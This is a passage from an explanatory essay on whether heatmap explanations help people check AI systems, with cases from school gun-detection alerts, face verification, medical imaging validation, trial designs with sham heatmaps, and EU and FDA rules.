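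The inspector general found no evidence of racial bias, although Allen's grandfather still suspects it. The Banner also reports that the software considers a moving object and not a person's race or gender. That does not rule out bias, because a network can respond to a property that nobody gave it as an input. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from a chest X-ray. A test for bias would compare the software's false alert rates for people with different skin colours who hold the same objects in the same way. The heatmap for one alert cannot show whether those rates differ, because it could be bright over the hand in either case.

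### A clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School

On 9 December 2025, ZeroEyes' system flagged a student in a corridor at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Florida. The student was wearing camouflage and a tactical vest and holding a clarinet at the shoulder like a rifle, according to a police report that News 6 obtained (*Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County*, 2025). The student had dressed as a military character from a Christmas film for a themed dress-up day.

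ZeroEyes' reviewers had little chance of knowing that. The company told Undark that the reviewers' screens stay blank until the software flags something, and that they see no live footage. The image they received appeared to show someone aiming a weapon at a door. They passed it on, and the school went into lockdown.

While an officer was searching the classrooms, dispatchers reported that the suspected rifle might be a band instrument. The officer found the student hiding with others in the band room. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) attributes the dispatchers' correction to a closer look at the flagged image, while News 6 attributes it to a further review of the school's cameras. If the Post is right, the image ZeroEyes' reviewers approved contained enough detail to raise doubt.

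The company accepts that its software mistook the clarinet for a weapon, but it does not accept that its staff were wrong to send the alert. Its co-founder, Sam Alaimo, told the Post that schools and police want an alert even if there is only "a fraction of a doubt". Omnilert similarly said in a statement to WMAR-2 News (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*) that its system sends anything that could be a firearm for review because missing a real gun is the worst outcome.

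This policy affects what an explanation can change. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told the Post that when a computer flags a gun and a reviewer has only seconds to decide, the reviewer will lean towards calling it a weapon. That resembles automation bias in doctors, but the employer may also want this.

A heatmap might have been useful at Lawton Chiles if it had been bright over the vest instead of the clarinet, because it would have suggested that the costume had raised the score. But a reviewer who saw camouflage, a vest and a rifle-like pose might have taken such a map as support for the alarm, since all three fit the idea of a gunman. The simplest check would again be to change the picture and show the software the same pose in ordinary clothes.

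### A gun that raised no alert

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed one student, wounded another and then killed himself. The school's Omnilert system raised no alert.

The school district and the company explain this differently. A district spokesperson said the next day that the shooter had been too far from the cameras (Axios, *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School*, 2025). Omnilert later told Undark that the shooter had not brandished the gun in view of any camera running gun detection, though there were cameras at the location. The company has since recommended that schools turn on detection for every eligible camera.

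If the district's account is right, the software may have analysed frames that showed the gun but scored them too low for an alert. An engineer could later make heatmaps for those frames to see whether the network had responded to the gun at all. If Omnilert's is right, the software never received a picture of the gun, so there would be nothing to map. Either way, a heatmap attached to alerts would not have helped that day, because nobody received an alert.

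A wounded student sued Omnilert and the firm that installed its system in May 2026. The complaint alleges that Omnilert removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website after the shooting, according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. Omnilert denies that its system malfunctioned, and the allegations remain unproven. A school's protection depends partly on the distance from the camera, where the camera points and which cameras run detection, none of which a heatmap shows.

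### How much a plausible map should change a reviewer's mind

None of the accounts of Kenwood or Lawton Chiles describes a heatmap. Omnilert's alerts can include enlarged images that highlight the suspected weapon, so reviewers may already know which object triggered the alert. A heatmap highlighting the packet or the clarinet would have confirmed that the model was responding to that object, which nobody disputed. A heatmap could still help if it usually highlighted the object in real alerts and irrelevant areas in false ones.

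The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose that 1 alert in 1,000 shows a real gun, and that reviewers find the heatmap plausible for 95% of real alerts and 80% of false ones. Out of 100,000 alerts, they would see:

| Alerts | Real gun | No gun | Share with a real gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 99,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Plausible heatmap | 95 | 79,920 | 1 in 842 |
| Implausible heatmap | 5 | 19,980 | 1 in 3,997 |

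A plausible map multiplies the odds of a real gun by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, which raises the reviewer's odds from 1:999 to about 1:841. An implausible map is more informative, since it divides the odds by four. But a company that discarded every alert with an implausible map would reduce reviewing by only a fifth and would miss 5 of the 100 real guns.

Whether a plausible or implausible heatmap should change the reviewer's decision depends on how much worse a missed gun is than a false alarm. If a school considers it 10,000 times worse, it should want the reviewer to send every alert with at least about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real. Alerts with either kind of heatmap are likely enough to be real, so the reviewer would send both.

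Nobody seems to have measured how often heatmaps look plausible for real and false gun alerts. The 80% figure is believable, though, because a detector that mistakes a clarinet for a rifle will probably respond to the clarinet. Chapagai and colleagues found a similar problem on chest X-rays, where heatmaps for wrong flags were nearly as concentrated on the chest as those for correct ones. If only 10% of false alerts had plausible maps, a plausible map would multiply the odds that an alert was real by 9.5, and about 1 in 106 alerts with plausible maps would be real.

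Reviewers can achieve more than that by looking at the picture itself. Matthews reports that, according to the inspector general, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software had flagged in Baltimore County. If 1 flag in 1,000 were real and this filter discarded no real guns, 1 forwarded alert in 40 would be real. A heatmap that highlights the flagged object adds very little for a reviewer who has already studied the picture.

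The proportion of alerts in Baltimore County that were correct is uncertain. Between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% of the forwarded alerts required the district to notify the police. Matthews warns against treating all the others as software errors, because some showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Even so, a score of 90% should not be read as a 90% chance that police will find a gun. A detector's score is a reliable probability only if it matches how often similar alerts have been correct, and a principal would learn more from that record than from a coloured overlay.

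Heatmaps may be more useful to the people who maintain the software. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that Baltimore County has 12 false positives a day, which would be about 4,400 a year. An engineer could group the heatmaps of those alerts, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with photographs of horses, and look for recurring causes such as shiny objects held near a pocket. The engineer could then test each suspected cause with edited footage.

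### Explaining two photographs at once

Face verification checks whether two photographs show the same person. A network converts each face into a list of numbers, and the system reports a match if the similarity between the two lists exceeds a threshold. The result depends on both photographs, so a heatmap of one makes sense only in relation to the other. For example, the same glasses might support a match with one picture and count against a match with another.

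*Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2023) introduced CorrRISE, a method for explaining face matches that needs no access to the network's internal workings. A program hides random parts of one photograph of the pair, leaves the other whole and records the similarity score. After many repetitions, it calculates the correlation between each pixel's visibility and the score. It then does the same for the other photograph.

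A simplified example has only two regions and four repetitions:

| Eyes | Mouth | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 0.5 |
| Visible | Hidden | 0.6 |
| Hidden | Visible | 0.3 |
| Hidden | Hidden | 0.4 |

The score is higher when the eyes are visible (correlation 0.89), so the eyes appear on the similarity map. It is lower when the mouth is visible (correlation −0.45), so the mouth appears on the dissimilarity map. The two maps let an examiner see separately which features the system treated as shared and which as different.

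Correlation ignores the size of the effect, which is a drawback here. If every change in the example were a hundred times smaller, the correlations and the maps would be the same. So a pair whose score hardly depends on any region could produce maps as vivid as those of a pair whose score depends heavily on the eyes.

Lu and colleagues score their maps with versions of the deletion and insertion tests that measure how the system's verification accuracy changes over a collection of face pairs. These tests are open to the usual objection that a face with parts removed is unlike the faces in the training data. The maps can't be compared with an expert outline, because no examiner can mark the one correct set of pixels that makes two faces look alike to a network.

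The experiments used public collections such as Labeled Faces in the Wild, which consists of news photographs, mostly of public figures. According to the collection's website, poor lighting, extreme poses, heavy obstruction and low resolution are not a major part of it, but these conditions are normal for security cameras. Many face networks take an input of 112×112 pixels. If a face on a camera still is only 20 pixels wide, the program has to enlarge it by a factor of 5.6, so each original pixel covers about 31 pixels of the enlarged picture. A heatmap could then show a neat boundary around an eye that the camera recorded in little detail.

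A pair of maps could still be more useful to a face examiner than a single map is to someone reviewing a gun alert. Suppose a system matches two strangers because they wear the same heavy glasses. If the similarity map is bright over the glasses, the examiner has a specific reason to discount the match and can test whether the glasses caused it by editing them out. The maps are less likely to help with two strangers whose faces look alike, because the system would respond to their eyes and noses, just as it does for two photographs of one person.

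### Few experiments with security staff

Few experiments have involved security staff, and none seems to have compared their decisions on the same alerts, bags or face matches with and without a heatmap. The closest studies are about other forms of machine advice.

People often make mistakes when matching faces, which leaves room for heatmaps to help. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) asked people to find a passport applicant in a list of similar faces selected by an algorithm. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specially trained face examiners did better than both groups by 20 percentage points.

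Advice can also change people's answers without making them better at the task. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some saw a label showing an earlier decision on whether the faces matched. The labels shifted their ratings towards that decision, but the volunteers were no better or worse at distinguishing matching pairs from non-matching ones. A heatmap might likewise make an examiner more willing to accept a match, whether or not it is correct.

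Baggage screeners have worked with marks on images for longer. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, tested screeners from two airports with an automatic explosives detector. Experienced screeners already found most complete bombs unaided, and the detector improved only their detection of bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year's experience improved on both. Screeners and the detector together found the most explosives when screeners could not overrule its alarms, but this also produced slightly more false alarms.

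Like the aneurysm marks shown to radiologists, these alarms are the detector's output, not an explanation of it. The screeners' results therefore show that a good detector can help, but they do not show that a heatmap would help anyone recognise a bad alarm.

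## What a convincing validation would test

Most experiments on heatmaps test one property at a time, so a method can pass one test and fail another. Four scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, have proposed testing several properties in sequence. Their framework, *Evaluating Explainability*, came out as a preprint in June 2025 and in a journal in January 2026. It reflects the scientists' own views, not FDA policy.

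### Four criteria in a fixed order

A developer who follows the framework tests a heatmap method for four things, in this order:

1. Consistency: the heatmap stays much the same when the image changes slightly, for example through noise or a small rotation.
2. Plausibility: the heatmap matches what an expert would mark.
3. Fidelity, another word for faithfulness: the heatmap reflects what the network used.
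4. Usefulness: medical professionals do the task better or faster with the heatmap than without it.

Testing the criteria in this order saves effort. Developers can test the first three on images they already have, but testing usefulness requires an experiment with doctors, which developers can skip for any method that fails an earlier test.

The results go on a scorecard that accompanies the device. The first part describes the method, software version, intended users and task, and known limitations, including cases where the heatmap fails. The second part gives the scores. The framework sets no pass marks, so developers have to choose and justify thresholds for each task. A hospital could compare two products' scorecards only if both developers had used the same measures.

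The scientists demonstrated the framework on 150 computer-generated mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. They trained a lesion detector and compared two heatmap methods. Ablation-CAM switches off parts of the network one at a time to measure how much each contributes to the output, while Eigen-CAM shows the dominant patterns in the network's feature maps.

The heatmaps changed noticeably when the scientists altered the X-ray dose or rotated the image, even though the detector's accuracy stayed stable. One rotation was large, at 50 degrees. Ablation-CAM matched the lesions better than Eigen-CAM did. It also did better on fidelity, because hiding the region it ranked highest lowered the detector's accuracy, whereas hiding Eigen-CAM's top region had little effect.

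These two results are not independent. The detector was meant to find the lesion, so it should fail when the lesion is hidden, and a method that marks the lesion more often will do better on both tests. The example therefore cannot show whether the fidelity test would detect a heatmap that is well placed but unfaithful. As *Evaluating Explainability* acknowledges, accuracy can also fall for causes unrelated to the network's reasoning, a familiar problem with deletion tests. Computer-generated images can avoid this problem because a program can produce the same breast with and without the lesion, so no black square is needed to hide it.

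The example leaves usefulness untested, since no doctor read the images.

The fixed order can also hide shortcuts that a classifier has learned. The framework itself describes a heatmap that highlights patient information in the background of a scan. Such a heatmap scores badly on plausibility but may correctly show how a flawed classifier works. A developer who followed the order strictly would reject the method before testing its fidelity, and might never learn about the flaw. An audit should therefore test fidelity before plausibility.

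### Matching the explanation to the task

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Medical Imaging*, Savage, Sulam and colleagues (2026) require an explanation to be technically robust, suit the people who use it and fit the clinical task. The first requirement largely overlaps with the FDA scientists' first three criteria, but adds a distinction between sufficient and necessary evidence. A region is sufficient if it can preserve the prediction on its own, and necessary if removing it changes the prediction. If a patient has pneumonia in both lungs and the network would predict pneumonia from either lung alone, each lung is sufficient but neither is necessary. A heatmap that is bright over both lungs does not show this.

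Under the third requirement, a heatmap may prove to be the wrong kind of explanation. When a network estimates a child's bone age, there is no single abnormality to mark, so similar earlier cases might explain the estimate better. Staging lung cancer requires measurements as well as locations. For a simple task such as measuring an aneurysm, an outline may be enough. A developer who used only the FDA scientists' framework could put a heatmap through three rounds of tests before discovering in the fourth that doctors needed something else.

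Savage and colleagues also suggest adapting explanations to individual users through their feedback, while continuing to check the explanations' reliability. Those checks would be essential because a radiologist can judge whether a heatmap looks right but not whether it reflects how the classifier reached its decision. A system that learns from radiologists' preferences could therefore make its heatmaps more convincing without making them more accurate.

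### How far practice falls short

Few developers have applied even the early criteria. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) cites a survey of 490 deep-learning radiology studies published between 2016 and January 2021. Of these, 179 included some form of explanation, and one formally measured its quality.

More recent work on mammograms has improved on this, but it mostly stops before the last criterion. Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, reviewed 14 studies and sorted them by the most demanding test each had applied:

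| Most demanding test of the explanation | Studies |
|---|---|
| Judging examples by eye | 5 |
| Measuring quality on the study's own data | 7 |
| Testing on data from elsewhere | 2 |
| Measuring the effect on readers or workflow | 0 |

None of the review's 14 studies, which develop or examine explanation methods for mammograms, tested readers. But the review left out conference papers, which are common in this field, and its studies do not include the experiments on automation bias among breast radiologists, which did test readers.

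One of the two studies that used outside data tested a network designed to produce its own explanations. At other hospitals, the explanations still highlighted the relevant parts of lesions, but the network's accuracy on some tasks declined. A hospital that checked only the explanations would have missed the decline.

In their review, Pesapane and colleagues also warn against using one test for every task, so they want researchers to state in advance what an explanation is supposed to show. For example, some networks estimate a woman's future risk of cancer instead of looking for an existing tumour. In one study, such a network's heatmaps concentrated on small areas when the cancer appeared within about a year, but reflected general features of the breast when it appeared after more than three years. A test based on lesion outlines would penalise even a faithful heatmap of the second kind.

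Some makers acknowledge the limits of their heatmaps. Harrison.ai's model Harrison.Rad 1.5 answers questions about X-rays and drafts reports. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) warn that its heatmaps are not "a direct delineation of pathology" and describe the explanations as exploratory. The model has no clearance for clinical use.

They tested the heatmaps on two public collections by counting how often the highlighted region fell within an expert's box:

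| Images | Correct answers | Heatmap hits |
|---|---|---|
| Bone X-rays with fractures | 90.2% | 78.7% |
| Chest X-rays | 61.2% | 90.2% |

Mall and colleagues take the chest result as evidence that the model looks in the right place even when its answer is wrong. That makes the heatmap a poor way for a radiologist to spot errors. The model got 38.8% of the chest cases wrong, but its heatmap missed in only 9.8%. Even if every miss coincided with a wrong answer, 29% of all cases would have a wrong answer and a well-placed heatmap. At least 74% of the model's errors on chest X-rays therefore came with a heatmap that looked right.

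The report calls the hit rate a fidelity score, but the hit rate measures localisation. The report also gives no hit rate for a random heatmap, so the size of the boxes may account for part of the result.

### A trial with sham heatmaps

A trial of usefulness needs to separate the effect of a heatmap's content from the effect of seeing any heatmap at all. A coloured overlay might make a radiologist pause and look again wherever the colours fall. Drug trials deal with a similar problem by giving some patients a placebo, and a heatmap trial could do the same with three groups of readers:

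- Readers in the first group see the scan and the AI's advice.
- Readers in the second group also see the true heatmap for that advice.
- Readers in the third group see a sham heatmap in place of the true one.

The sham heatmap must look believable but carry no information about the scan. One option is to take the heatmap of another patient to whom the AI gave the same diagnosis and stretch it to fit the new patient's anatomy. This would work for lung nodules, which can appear almost anywhere in the lungs, but not for an enlarged heart, because the borrowed heatmap would also be bright over the heart. Before the trial, radiologists outside it could check that they can't tell the real heatmaps from the shams by their general appearance.

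The wrong advice should come from mistakes the AI actually made, because a heatmap may reveal that researchers have altered the advice. Researchers could collect such mistakes by running the AI on old scans for which a biopsy or later scans have settled the diagnosis.

The table shows how the researchers might interpret three hypothetical results.

| Wrong advice followed: no heatmap | True heatmap | Sham heatmap | Likely interpretation |
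|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 18% | 36% | The heatmap's content helps |
| 36% | 18% | 18% | Any overlay makes readers look again |
| 36% | 36% | 50% | True heatmaps add nothing and misplaced ones mislead |

In the second case, a hospital could get the same benefit more cheaply by showing a reminder to check the scan.

Each reader should stay in one group. A radiologist who saw both true and sham heatmaps could learn from the shams to ignore the true ones. Randomly assigning each reader to one group would also prevent practice effects, since nobody would read the same scan twice.

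The researchers must also measure how often readers follow the AI's advice when it is right. Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time and a heatmap halves the share of wrong advice that readers follow, from 36% to 18%. In 1,000 readings there are 50 pieces of wrong advice, so the heatmap prevents 9 errors. But if readers also follow only 92% of correct advice instead of 95%, they reject another 28 or 29 correct diagnoses, and the heatmap does more harm than good. It reduces total errors only if acceptance of correct advice falls by less than about one percentage point, so a trial that measured only automation bias could lead to the approval of a harmful product.

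### How large the trial must be

The mammography study with altered advice found a fall from about 36% to 18%. A trial should have a good chance of detecting an effect of that size if it is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which they call the trial's power, and accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that does not exist. If *p* is the share of wrong advice that readers follow without the heatmap and *q* is the share with it, each group needs

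wrong cases = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% power. With p = 0.36 and q = 0.18,

wrong cases = 7.85 × (0.2304 + 0.1476) / 0.0324 ≈ 92

If the AI errs on 5% of scans, readers have to assess 92 / 0.05 = 1,840 scans per group to see 92 errors in each.

The formula treats every decision as independent, but one radiologist may follow the AI habitually while another rarely does. Ten decisions by the same person therefore tell researchers less than one decision each by ten people. The standard correction multiplies the sample by

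1 + (m − 1) × r

where *m* is the number of wrong cases per reader and *r* is the correlation between decisions by the same reader. If each reader meets 12 errors and *r* is 0.1, the factor is 2.1. Each group then needs 17 readers. Each of them must assess 240 scans to meet 12 errors, which comes to 4,080 readings per group.

The effect may also be smaller than a halving. After statistical adjustment, the mammography result was closer to a fall from 36% to 24%.

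| Fall in wrong advice followed | Wrong cases, if independent | Readings, if independent | Readers, with correction | Readings, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% to 18% | 92 | 1,840 | 17 | 4,080 |
| 36% to 24% | 225 | 4,500 | 40 | 9,600 |

Each figure is for one group, so a trial with three groups needs three times that number. Even the tripled figures are somewhat too low, because several readers would see the same scans, and a scan that misleads one reader is likely to mislead others.

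Researchers could save time by including more wrong AI advice. If a quarter of the advice were wrong, 368 independent readings per group would include 92 with wrong advice. But readers would soon notice how unreliable the AI was and become more sceptical than they would be at work. Researchers could compromise on an error rate of around 10%, then weight the results to match the AI's real error rate.

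### The same trial for camera footage

Security staff could take part in a similar trial, deciding in a few seconds whether to forward each alert. Gun detectors have the opposite shortage, though, because false alerts are plentiful and real guns are rare. If 1 alert in 1,000 showed a real gun, a group would need to review 92,000 alerts to see 92 real guns.

Researchers would have to stage most of the gun cases, with actors carrying replicas past the school's usual cameras. The same actors should also walk the same routes with phones, umbrellas and musical instruments. Otherwise reviewers might identify the gun cases by recognising the actors, or the detector might respond to something in the staged scenes other than the gun.

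Deciding which alerts are correct is harder in security video than in medicine. A biopsy can show whether a lump is cancer, but an alert for a replica gun can count as false or justified, depending on the standard. For each alert, researchers could record both whether the object was a firearm and whether a trained officer who saw only those frames would want to know about it. The second is a fairer test of the reviewer.

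For detectors of unusual behaviour, the correct label may be unclear even when the full facts are known. A man trying the doors of several cars could be a thief or could have forgotten where he parked. A panel with a written definition, the whole video and any later incident report could label such clips. Members should first label them separately, because their rate of disagreement would indicate how accurately anyone could label them.

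Missed events are also harder to find in security video. A cancer that a radiologist overlooks usually becomes apparent later, but a theft that nobody notices may leave no record. Someone would have to watch a random sample of the footage that raised no alert. A site with 100 cameras records 2,400 hours a day, so even a 1% sample of that takes 24 hours to watch at normal speed.

Face matching is the easiest security task to test this way, because researchers can use photographs of people whose identities they know. The pair of sham heatmaps would come from two other people's photographs.

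### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act places the strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices that use AI. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly, and must supply instructions that cover performance, limitations and human oversight. Under the article on oversight, the people in charge of a system should be able to guard against automation bias.

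These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules

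Medical devices fall under the later date. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, lists biometrics and law enforcement among the uses in Annex III. Whether a camera system is covered depends on its purpose. Software that searches a crowd for a face is more clearly a biometric system than a gun detector that doesn't identify people.

The duties for medical devices could still become lighter. The amended Act lets the European Commission limit requirements where product law already gives equal protection. In December 2025 the Commission had also proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act's product list to make compliance easier, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025).

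Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people also have a right to request an explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk system from Annex III to make a decision that seriously affects them. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A written account could do this, but a heatmap alone probably could not, because it doesn't show how people used the output. The right does not extend to medical devices.

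In the United States, developers of programs that analyse medical images cannot avoid FDA oversight by adding an explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* points out that an exemption for some decision-support software does not cover such programs. In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles in which they ask developers to tell users about a device's purpose, performance, data and limitations and, where appropriate, how the model works. The principles are not binding and do not apply to security cameras.

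None of these rules requires heatmaps. They mostly require information that lets people use a system safely, which a developer could provide through error rates for different patient groups, reliable confidence scores or a clear list of known failures. The European standards may eventually be more specific, but as of October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared.

### Validating the model or explaining the case

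*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that regulators should not require explanations, and that current methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. It recommends testing the model thoroughly, on data both from the hospitals where it was developed and from elsewhere, as a more direct way to establish that it is safe.

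A hospital can check whether a diagnosis was right, but usually not whether a heatmap showed the real reason for it. This is a practical reason to spend money on a larger validation study, which produces evidence about patients, rather than on heatmaps that may only offer reassurance.

Defenders of explanations reply that accuracy does not show whether a model is right for good reasons. Chest drains are a difficult case for the validation-first view because doctors everywhere use them to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Suppose 80% of the pneumothorax patients in each test collection already have a drain, and a model detects 95% of these cases but only 40% of the untreated ones. Its overall detection rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%. Tests at ten more hospitals with a similar mix of patients would confirm that figure, even though the model misses most of the patients who still need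 a diagnosis.

A validation study could expose this by reporting results for untreated patients separately, but someone has to think of it. Heatmaps that repeatedly highlight drains could give them the idea, which is a reason for developers and auditors to use heatmaps. However, this gives a radiologist little reason to trust the heatmap of one patient.

Innani and colleagues take a middle position. They do not consider explanations necessary in every case, but they think explanations contribute strongly to trust when a tool is new, a decision carries high stakes, or regulators are reviewing a product. They would ask for less when a pathologist can inspect the output directly, as with an outline of the cells that the program counted.

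Other researchers would replace heatmaps with models that people can understand directly. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* argues that the case for such models is strong wherever they perform as well as ordinary ones, but that explanations added after training remain crucial for auditing the systems hospitals already use. Pesapane and colleagues put more weight on testing. They would accept a model that nobody fully understands if its developers set acceptance tests in advance, checked it across scanners and populations, and kept monitoring it after hospitals began using it.
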